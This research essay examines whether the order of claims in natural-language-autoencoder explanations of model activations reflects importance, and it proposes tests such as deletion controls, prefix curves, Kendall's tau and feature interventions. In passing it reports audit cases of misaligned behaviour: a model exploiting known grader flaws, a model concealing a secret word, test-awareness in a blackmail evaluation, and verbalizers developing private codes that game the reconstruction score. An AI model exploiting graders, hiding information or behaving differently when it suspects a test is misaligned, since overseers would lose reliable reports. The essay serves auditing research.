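Each penalty also produced a separate verbalizer. The few words that remain at a penalty of 0.03 needn't be the opening of the text at 0.002, and in the usual template they would be at its end. In some earlier trials, which continued training from Anthropic's released NLAs, the shorter explanations tended to look like cut-down versions of the originals. This mildly supports the idea that the short text nests inside the long one, but it comes from reading a few samples. The runs also lasted only 250 rounds, and explanations were still getting shorter under the two small penalties when training stopped.

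### Information that training displaces

The length penalty removed information by discouraging longer text. Ordinary training can also remove information without a penalty. For example, Bazzani and Mossing saw scores decline after the first 100 rounds on the two tests that test for information the model has computed but the text doesn't state.

For hidden mathematical reasoning, they gave Qwen3-8B 4,913 competition problems and made it answer without writing out any steps. For each problem, the NLA generated five explanations of the activation at the colon after "Answer". Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether any of the five named a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formulas. For historical period, they used 996 prose excerpts written between 1700 and 1920. The judge had to assign each excerpt to one of three periods, using explanations of activations at four positions.

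Bazzani and Mossing suspect that text more helpful for reconstruction displaces this information. In the extreme case, a verbalizer could just repeat the context. When they gave an NLA the activations from 12 consecutive positions, its explanations contained, on average, a run of 11.2 tokens copied from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. The 12-position NLA still did better on the historical period test, so copying doesn't always displace the information an auditor wants.

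On other scores, explanations kept getting better for most of training. These scores measured how well they revealed a secret word that the model had learned to conceal, and how well they named a concept that the researchers had added to the activations. The scores for identifying the age of a blog's author and for detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer stayed roughly flat after the early rise. Bazzani and Mossing think activations may contain little information about these. Whether better reconstruction helps an auditor therefore depends on what the auditor is looking for.

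Truncation might push the mathematical technique to the end of the list, but these scores wouldn't show it, because they count a mention anywhere in the text and don't record its position. If training has displaced a claim altogether, a reader can't tell from a well-ordered list that it is missing.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found an omission of this kind in their blackmail test. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote openly that it suspected a test, yet even the explanations of neighboring tokens didn't mention this suspicion, which is the claim an auditor would most want to see first. The activations at that layer may not have contained the suspicion, or it may have contributed too little to reconstruction.

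### Deleting claims and flipping them

These results concern kinds of information. Ranking the claims in one explanation requires changing them one at a time, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did in their deletion experiment. Claude Haiku 4.5 split explanations from the Opus 4.6 NLA into claims about the input text and judged whether each was true.

True claims mattered more to the reconstruction than false ones on average, and false claims related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones. Both patterns were noisy, and the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

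Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstructor responds to closeness, and that truth matters only because true claims tend to be the closest. An explanation that names the wrong Korean chronicle still places the text at the Korean court, so the reconstructor does better with the wrong name than with nothing. They also point out that every deleted claim was about the input. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about where a claim about the model's plans or suspicions would rank.

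Deleting a claim changes the length and format of the text as well as its content. Dingeto avoided this by *flipping* claims, or replacing one claim with a false alternative and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. The reconstruction score is scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If flipping a claim barely changes the score, the reconstruction did not depend on that claim's content.

The audit covered 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using ordinary web text. The explanations had an overall reconstruction score of 0.84. Replacing a claim with a false version lowered the score by more than 0.02 in 4.2% of cases, by more than 0.05 in 2.1%, and by more than 0.10 in 1.6%. So the reconstruction was about as good with the false version for 96% to 98% of the claims, depending on the threshold.

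The result depends on careful editing. One of the two models that Dingeto tried as an editor often rewrote the surrounding text too, which inflated the share of claims that seemed to matter by a factor of about seven. The editor used for the audit changed only the target claim 99.3% of the time.

Paraphrasing whole explanations left the score at 0.75, but masking all their content words reduced it to 0.04. The content words matter together, even though hardly any of them matters alone. One reason is that the activation contains few specifics. Linear probes recovered specific facts from it at only about 6% above chance, compared with about 18% for the gist. Dingeto treats the 2% figure as a lower bound because the method isn't very sensitive. In one control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

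Ranking specific claims by these small drops would be nearly impossible, because random noise alone produced changes of up to about 0.017, which would leave most of the 1,517 claims tied. But the drops measure the effect of swapping a claim for another of the same kind, whereas truncation removes the claim entirely. Suppose an explanation names one Korean king and the text is about another. Swapping the names might leave the score unchanged, but cutting the claim would remove the information that the text involves a Korean king. The claim could therefore belong early in the explanation under truncation, even if naming a different king doesn't affect the reconstruction.

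### False claims with a high rank

In the web text audit, most flips didn't matter. Dingeto's private codes are more troubling, because they make the reconstruction depend on false claims. In one of the artificial stories used to find them, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The explanation placed her at a market with a mirror and added two predictions about what came next, yet it scored 0.94.

| Claim | True? | Drop in score when flipped |
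|---|---|---|
| She goes on to paint | No | 0.14 |
| She carries a mirror | No | 0.11 |
| She is at the market | No | 0.10 |
| Her name is Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| She finds a shell | No | 0.00 |

When the claims are sorted by their effect on the reconstruction, the top three are false and the only true one is fourth. The top claim describes an event from later in the story, which the activation couldn't have contained information about. The verbalizer and reconstructor had evidently come to use "paint" as a code for something else.

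All five ordinary training runs developed codes like this. For the details involved, the share of claims the reconstruction depended on was 0.30 to 0.80 higher than the share that were true. In a test on Pythia-160M, a small real language model, the reconstruction depended on 48% of the words stated, while only 6% were true. The models were small and their vocabularies restricted, so these rates shouldn't be assumed to hold for the large NLAs. But they show that a claim can rank near the top in importance to the reconstruction for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

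For larger models, the evidence concerns the number of false claims. Lek and colleagues, who developed Flow-NLA, retrained ordinary NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B and followed them through training. An index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects rose with FVE (correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly flat rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs, so the increase may depend on the model or on how the judge counts.

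The explanations also became more useful during the same training. A judge model given only the explanation got better at telling closely related texts apart. The four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models show the same combination. Between 76% and 93% of their assertions were unsupported or contradicted by the text, but the judge still picked the right continuation out of ten at least 96% of the time.

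An example from Lek and colleagues makes this less puzzling. The source text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and gives the singer's real name. The explanation contains several invented real names, all wrong, but a reader still learns that the text gives somebody's real name. Under truncation, a claim like this could appear near the front because of the part that is right, and a reader could not separate that part from the rest.

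Changing the reward changes which claims appear. Flow-NLA, which uses a different reward, was about as useful as the ordinary method, but a smaller share of its assertions were unsupported or contradicted. The share fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus. The activations came from the same models in each comparison, so a ranking learned from one reward would partly reflect that reward, even if the activation stayed the same.

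### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld think there is a more basic problem than false details. A sentence can identify an activation well enough to reconstruct it without describing what the activation does. In their example about softening bad news, someone could replace the model's supposed decision with a false purpose, such as estimating the reader's social class. The score would change only as much as the new wording changed the predicted vector, so if the vector barely changed, the false account would score about as well as the true one.

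Their second example returns to the question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas. The first phrase helps explain how the model got from Dallas to Austin, while the second only gives the state's nickname. If a reconstructor recovered only Texas from each phrase, the two would score equally. They acknowledge that a real activation contains more than Texas, so the scores would differ somewhat in practice.

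This argument is about what the score can establish, and it doesn't show how often a claim's usefulness for reconstruction differs from its correctness as an explanation. A true statement about the model's purpose may well help reconstruction, and truncation would then reward putting it early. But the reward would be for improving the reconstruction, not for explaining the model correctly.

Dingeto reports a related result from models trained to keep chosen facts easy to read from their activations. In the artificial stories, new NLAs trained on these models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the reconstruction depended on them. But changing the activation barely altered what the model did, so Dingeto warns that such content can be present and have almost no effect on behavior. As in the two-direction example, a fact can be true and important for reconstruction while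 making almost no difference to the output.

### When an edited explanation steers the model

The best reply is that people have changed what the model did by editing explanations. The switch from a rabbit to a mouse worked about half the time. A second experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is more informative here because the edit was much smaller.

The system prompt in this experiment contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers took explanations of a single token at the end of the formula and changed "reward" to "penalty". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, averaged the difference over five explanations, and added it to the model's activation at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and adding a random vector had a weaker effect. Since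 the edit didn't insert the desired answer, it can't have worked just by making a particular word more likely.

This result suggests that reconstruction importance is related to causal importance. The word "reward" changed the predicted vector in a direction that the model uses. Šekrst and Geld accept this but argue that it doesn't show the state to be a *belief* about rewards. The state could be a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs. Their objection to the explanation's wording is fair, but it matters less for a ranking by causal importance, which needs only the size of the effect.

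The steering experiments don't measure that size in a useful way, because the researchers rescale the difference vector to a strength of their choice before adding it to the activation. An edit that hardly changes the reconstruction gives a short vector and an edit that changes it a lot gives a long one, but rescaling can make both equally strong. The experiments therefore show that a claim points in a direction with causal influence, but not that claims with a larger effect on reconstruction have a larger effect on behavior. Comparing two claims would require editing each separately and adding the two vectors without rescaling them.

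The effects were also fragile. The model's choice between odd and even changed with small details of the prompt, and the reward experiment didn't seem reproducible through Anthropic's public interface. In the rhyming experiment, replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. So a claim about a planned rhyme may describe the activations at two layers equally well, even if editing it changes the model's output at only one of them.

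The auditing test supports a link between better reconstruction and explanations that contain what auditors need. The test's model, a version of Haiku 3.5, had learned from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of flaws in grading systems. Agents with an NLA could discover that the model knew it was exploiting those flaws, even without access to its training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. As the NLA trained and its reconstruction improved, mentions of the flaws generally became more common, apart from an unexplained spike about halfway through.

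This success depended on the layer. An NLA trained on activations from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but never the general idea that they were known flaws in the grader. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the fictional study. A mention might come partly from those weights and be weak evidence of how much of the activation concerned the flaws. The researchers also counted mentions anywhere in the text, and the agents could search as many explanations as they liked, so the audit could have gone just as well if the crucial claim had always come last.

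## Tests of whether position tracks importance

No one has published a systematic test of claim order in an NLA trained with random truncation, but researchers have already built most of what such a test needs. Many of the tests give the reconstructor an incomplete explanation. Researchers need to fix a flaw in that procedure first, because it could make a meaningless order look like a ranking by importance.

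### The trap in deletion tests

Deleting a claim may leave a text unlike anything in the reconstructor's training data. The drop in FVE would then reflect both the lost information and the reconstructor's errors on unfamiliar input.

People who study text classifiers ran into this problem years ago. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) traces the basic test to a 2017 paper by Samek and colleagues. The test assumes that if certain words matter to a model's prediction, masking them should lower its performance more than masking random words. Hooker and colleagues objected in 2019 that the masked texts were unlike the model's training data, so they retrained the model after masking. Retraining takes a lot of computation and produces a different model from the one under study.

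Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, illustrate the problem with a classifier that labels single words as positive or negative. Suppose someone measures a word's importance by replacing it with a special mask token. That token never appeared in training, so the classifier's output for it depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random seed. Every importance score includes this arbitrary output.

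They addressed this by training on partial texts from the start. For each text, they added a copy that kept a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points, averaged over six datasets, and raised accuracy on partial texts by up to 22.9 points. It also changed which explanations looked good. On one dataset, a random search had found small sets of words that left an ordinary model as confident as the full text did. With the models trained on partial texts, the same search found only sets that lowered confidence by about 15 points.

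Madsen and colleagues extended this by masking between 0 and 100% of the words in half of each training batch. They also used a statistical test to check whether the model's internal states on a masked text resemble those on familiar data. After each round of masking, they recalculated the importance of the remaining words, because a word can become more important once its near-duplicate is masked.

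Random truncation also trains the reconstructor on partial texts, but only on prefixes. If the cuts fall between claims, training covers only five of the 31 possible combinations of five claims, the ones that start with the first claim and have no gaps. Deleting the last claim leaves one of these prefixes, but deleting any other claim leaves a text that training didn't cover, because it has a gap or lacks the first claim.

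This biases deletion tests toward the ranking they are supposed to check. Suppose each of five claims contributes 0.05 to FVE, and any unfamiliar gap lowers FVE by another 0.04. Deleting the last claim then lowers FVE by 0.05, and deleting any other lowers it by 0.09. If an unfamiliar opening impairs reconstruction more than a later gap does, the drops could shrink steadily from the first claim to the last, and a researcher would find a ranking among equally useful claims.

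The fix is to freeze the verbalizer and train a new reconstructor on random selections of its claims, in random order. This needs only regression, not reinforcement learning, so it should take much less compute than training another NLA. It would not remove private codes, since the new reconstructor could learn them from the same verbalizer's texts.

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) looked for the steps in a model's written reasoning that it needs to reach the right answer. A single step that states the answer would pass that test without explaining anything, so they also required the shortened reasoning to be reasonably probable as the model's own writing. A researcher could add a similar check for an NLA by calculating how probable each shortened explanation is under the verbalizer and discarding the least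 probable ones.

### Comparing prefix curves

A *prefix curve* plots FVE against the length of the prefix. The demonstration page for *NLA v3* gives the numbers for one, line by line. A curve that rises steeply and then flattens can come from either a good order or repetition. If five claims all mention the same rabbit, whichever comes first supplies nearly all the FVE, so every order has the same steep curve.

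A test therefore has to compare the learned order with other orders of the same claims. Suppose an explanation has four independent claims, worth 0.30, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05 in the order the verbalizer wrote them.

| Order | One claim | Two | Three | Four | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.513 |
| Learned | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.488 |
| Random (mean of all orders) | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.406 |
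| Learned, reversed | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.325 |

The learned order achieves 76% of the greedy order's advantage over a random order. A high percentage across many activations would support the claim that position tracks importance, and a percentage near zero would count against it. The average should weight prefixes by the truncation distribution used in training, because the verbalizer was rewarded under that distribution.

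A researcher can use the same measurements to check whether a single order is best. Four claims have 24 possible orders, and running the reconstructor on 15 combinations of claims is enough to score them all. If measurement noise makes the average uncertain by 0.02, two orders tie for best in this example. They differ only in the order of the last two claims, so only the top two ranks are well defined. Checking every order is also safer than greedy selection.

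Another comparison uses the original reconstructor, which was trained with truncation. In ordinary NLAs, shuffling a complete explanation hardly lowers FVE. If shuffling lowered FVE much more after truncation training, the reconstructor would be getting information from the positions of the claims. That information could be each feature's strength or an arbitrary convention, and the graded test below can help tell which.

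### Measuring stability with Kendall's tau

To test stability, a researcher can sample several explanations of one activation, match the claims that mean the same thing, and compare their ranks. *Kendall's tau* is a standard measure of agreement between two orders. For every pair of items, check whether both orders put the same one first. If $C$ pairs agree, $D$ pairs disagree and there are $n$ items, then

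$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Identical orders have a tau of 1, reversed orders have −1, and unrelated orders average 0.

Suppose one explanation lists an animal, a poem, a rhyme and the final token, while another lists the poem, the animal, the final token and the rhyme. Four items make six pairs. Two pairs appear in opposite orders in the two lists: the animal and the poem, and the rhyme and the final token. The other four pairs appear in the same order, so tau is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33.

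A single comparison is weak evidence with so few claims, because two unrelated orders of four claims have a 1 in 6 chance of a tau of at least 0.67. Over 500 activations, though, the average tau would rarely be more than about 0.04 from zero by chance.

Matching claims between explanations is harder than calculating tau. If two explanations share only two claims, tau has to be 1 or −1, so the researcher should also report how many claims matched. Merging redundant claims before comparing makes sense. Claims with nearly equal gains will often swap places, and those swaps shouldn't count as failures. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the verbalizer's word choices are, should be the same as in training, because a lower one would raise tau without making the order more meaningful.

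A fixed template would also produce a high tau, so the result needs a baseline. The researcher can label each claim by type, such as genre, topic, quotation or final token, and calculate tau between explanations of *different* activations. If two explanations of the same activation agree no better than explanations of unrelated ones, the stable order comes from a writing habit. Only agreement above that baseline reflects the particular activation.

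Retraining from a new random seed is a harder test. Bazzani and Mossing trained each of their NLA variants from three seeds, which gives three pairs of runs to compare for each variant. Their results also show that relying on one run is risky. Scores on whether explanations revealed that Qwen had made up a fact varied so much between seeds that Bazzani and Mossing decided not to use them to compare NLAs.

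Changing the truncation distribution should change the order of some claims, so this test needs a prediction made in advance. If very short prefixes become more common, long claims should move back and short ones forward, while claims of similar length should mostly keep their order. Changes that follow this pattern would support the theory, but they would also mean that a claim's rank depends partly on its length. A reader can most trust the order of two claims when it stays the same under every reasonable distribution.

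### Starting from shuffled summaries

Claims can appear in the same order across seeds simply because every run begins with the same summaries. The experiments in *how robust are natural language autoencoders* suggest checking this by changing the summaries. To test order, a program could rearrange the paragraphs of existing summaries without asking Claude for new ones.

The test needs at least three warm starts, one with the summaries in their usual order, one with the order reversed and one with it shuffled. Each should go through reinforcement learning twice, once with truncation and once without. The runs without truncation should largely keep their starting order. If the truncated runs all end up with the same order, truncation is the likely cause. If each truncated run stays close to its starting order, the order is inherited from the warm start.

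A reversed start can fail even if a better order exists, because a verbalizer trained on reversed summaries may never produce that order. Shuffled summaries avoid this problem because they teach the verbalizer to write claims in many orders. They also keep the drift penalty from favoring any order, since all orders start out equally probable. If shuffled starts converge and reversed ones don't, a best order probably exists but training can't always reach it.

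The researcher should measure tau between runs about every hundred steps throughout training, because reordering claims may take longer than removing the sentence about Carthage did.

Even with convergence, a verbalizer might have worked out roughly what the input text was and ranked its features as any reader of the text would. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared earlier verbalization methods with a language model that received only the input text. On questions such as which currency a country uses, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.64 on average when given only the text, the same as the best method using activations. For a second model, the best method using activations scored 0.61, against 0.68 for text alone.

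One control is to give another language model the text and the list of claims, ask it to rank them, and compare its ranking with the verbalizer's order. If its ranking matches that order as well as the measured gains do, the order doesn't have to reflect anything specific to the activation.

A language model's ranking of reasoning steps by importance is no substitute for measuring their influence. Nikankin and colleagues removed steps one at a time, starting with those ranked least important, as long as the model still reached the right answer. They ranked the steps by measured influence inside the model, by Gemini 2.5 Pro's opinion, and at random. In all ten comparisons, Gemini's ranking left more steps in place than the random one did. For one model, 23% of the steps remained when ranked by measured influence, 26% when ranked at random, and 32% when ranked by Gemini.

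### Does the stronger concept come first?

The cleanest test of faithfulness adds something to the activation that isn't in the text, at a strength the researcher chooses. Bazzani and Mossing have most of the machinery for this. They made vectors for 58 concepts by comparing the model's activations on 64 pairs of passages for each concept. They then added one concept at a time while Qwen3-8B processed 48 documents:

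$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\, m\, v$$

Here $v$ is the concept's vector, scaled to length 1, $m$ is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A judge model then checked whether the explanation mentioned the concept. The researchers dropped xylophones because adding that vector didn't make Qwen talk about xylophones, and this check is sensible to copy.

They recorded only whether the concept appeared, so a test of order would also need to record where it appeared. A better test would also add two concepts at once. Suppose a researcher adds "ocean" at a strength of 0.6 and "justice" at 0.3, then repeats the experiment with the strengths swapped. If the vectors are at right angles to each other and to the original activation, the stronger concept makes up about 25% of the squared length of the result and the weaker about 6%. If the order of claims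 reflects strength, it should change when the strengths are swapped. A verbalizer that always names the ocean first, perhaps because oceans are easier to describe, would put the stronger concept first in exactly half the cases.

Bazzani and Mossing added their vectors at layer 12, while the NLA normally receives activations from layer 24. The layers in between could strengthen one concept and weaken another, so the researcher should measure each concept's strength by how far it moves the activation at layer 24. The researcher should also run the test on an ordinary NLA from the same warm start, a comparison that the informal observations from *NLA v3* lacked.

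Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that the *frequency* of a claim can follow a graded change. They added or subtracted a vector for the model's awareness of being tested, then checked explanations at 50 random tokens of each response. In three safety evaluations, explanations mentioned testing less often as they subtracted more of the vector. In six others, explanations almost never mentioned testing to begin with. They warn that these rates are useful only for comparisons, and that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model is 20% confident. Position would need the same caution, since coming first doesn't show how much more important a feature is than the others.

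Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide another template for the test in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, where they did arithmetic with activations. In a classic example of such arithmetic, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" should give something close to "queen". They built 30,176 such combinations and used the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models to sample four explanations of each.

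| Word | Share of explanations that name it |
|---|---|
| Target ("queen") | 80–87% |
| First added word ("king") | 27–34% |
| Second added word ("woman") | 45–78% |
| Subtracted word ("man") | almost none |

These figures are for activations taken at the words themselves. Two controls suggest that the verbalizer didn't just infer the target from the added words. Explanations that mentioned neither added word named the target even more often, in 91–95% of cases. Where the activation for "woman" alone never led to "queen", the combination still did 77–82% of the time. But when activations were taken a few tokens later, at the token for the speaker's role, explanations named none of the four words.

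Verbalizers respond sensibly to the direction and sign of what a researcher adds, even without training on combined vectors. The obvious extension is to mix two activations in changing proportions, such as 90% "ocean" and 10% "justice", then 80% and 20%. If position tracks importance, the order of the two words should reverse at around 50%. Because the proportions add up to 1, mixing keeps whatever all activations have in common. Subtracting one activation from another removes this shared part, which is why Blasi Núñez and colleagues think such differences are unlike the NLA's training data.

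Another experiment applied the NLAs to the differences between ordinary models and versions trained to hide a secret word. Explanations that named the secret word tended not to mention that the model was hiding something, and vice versa. Explanations are short, so a strong concept may have left no room for a weaker one. In a graded test, the weaker concept may therefore be missing from the explanation rather than appearing late in it, and the researcher should count those cases separately.

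The second warning is that an explanation's opening words can mislead. Some of the models had been trained on harmful financial or medical advice. The explanations typically began with a label for genre and format, such as "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure", and mentioned the subject only in passing. An AI agent that used these explanations to work out what had changed mistook the recurring label for the main finding. Its reports scored 2.67 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.55 for the best method. These NLAs had no truncation training, which would have to change openings of this kind.

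### Intervening on the named features

The graded test can show that a claim's position follows the feature's size, but not that it follows the feature's effect on the model. To test whether position follows effect, the researcher has to change each feature inside the model and compare the effects with the order of the claims.

The rabbit and mouse experiment edited a claim and added the resulting difference vector to the activation. This method isn't independent enough as a test, because the vector comes from the reconstructor. The edits can also be unnaturally strong. The word "rabbit" disappeared from the rhymes only when the added vector was at least half as long as the activation, which may be far stronger than the original plan to write "rabbit".

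It is better to find each feature's direction without the NLA, from passages that do and don't contain the feature, and then remove whatever the activation has along it. If $v$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, and $\bar h$ is the average activation, the edited activation is

$$h' = h - \left[v\cdot(h-\bar h)\right]v$$

The effect of removing a feature is the change in the probabilities of what the model writes next. For a planned rhyme, this has to include the whole next line, because the next word alone might not change. Removing an equal amount along a random direction shows how much disruption any edit of that size would cause.

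Suppose the results for one explanation are as follows.

| Position and claim | Gain in FVE | Change in output when removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Genre | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 2. Animal | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 3. Tone | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 4. Planned rhyme | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Tau between position and gain is 1, so the order of the claims perfectly matches their ranking by reconstruction gain. Their ranking by effect on the output is animal, rhyme, genre, tone. This ranking agrees with the positions on three pairs of claims and disagrees on three, so tau between position and effect is 0.

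A positive result would be more convincing than a negative one, because removing a feature may have no effect if the model holds the same information at another token or layer. This may have happened when replacing the activation failed to change Opus 4.6's rhyme. The method also works only for features that someone can capture in contrasting passages, which is easy for an animal but hard for a half-remembered quotation.

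Whether position tracks relevance to an auditor needs a separate test, and a small change to existing evaluations could provide one. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, a book's period or a writer's native language, using 32 wordings of the question. For almost every wording, the model did better with NLA explanations than with the text. A researcher could repeat this with only the first claim of each explanation, then with one claim from a random position. If the first claim did no better than the random one, position would be of little use for that audit.

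### Reading the combined results

| Pattern of results | What position can mean |
|---|---|
| The learned order does no better than random orders | Nothing about importance |
| It does better, but changes with the order of the warm-start summaries | Mostly an inherited layout |
| The first claims are stable and the rest change places | The first claims help reconstruction most, and the others have no reliable rank |
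| Shuffled starts and new seeds lead to the same order, but the truncation distribution changes it | Usefulness for reconstruction, partly depending on length |
| The stronger added concept comes first, but interventions don't match the order | How much of the activation a feature takes up |
| Interventions match the order as well | A rough guide to influence on the model, for the kinds of text and feature tested |
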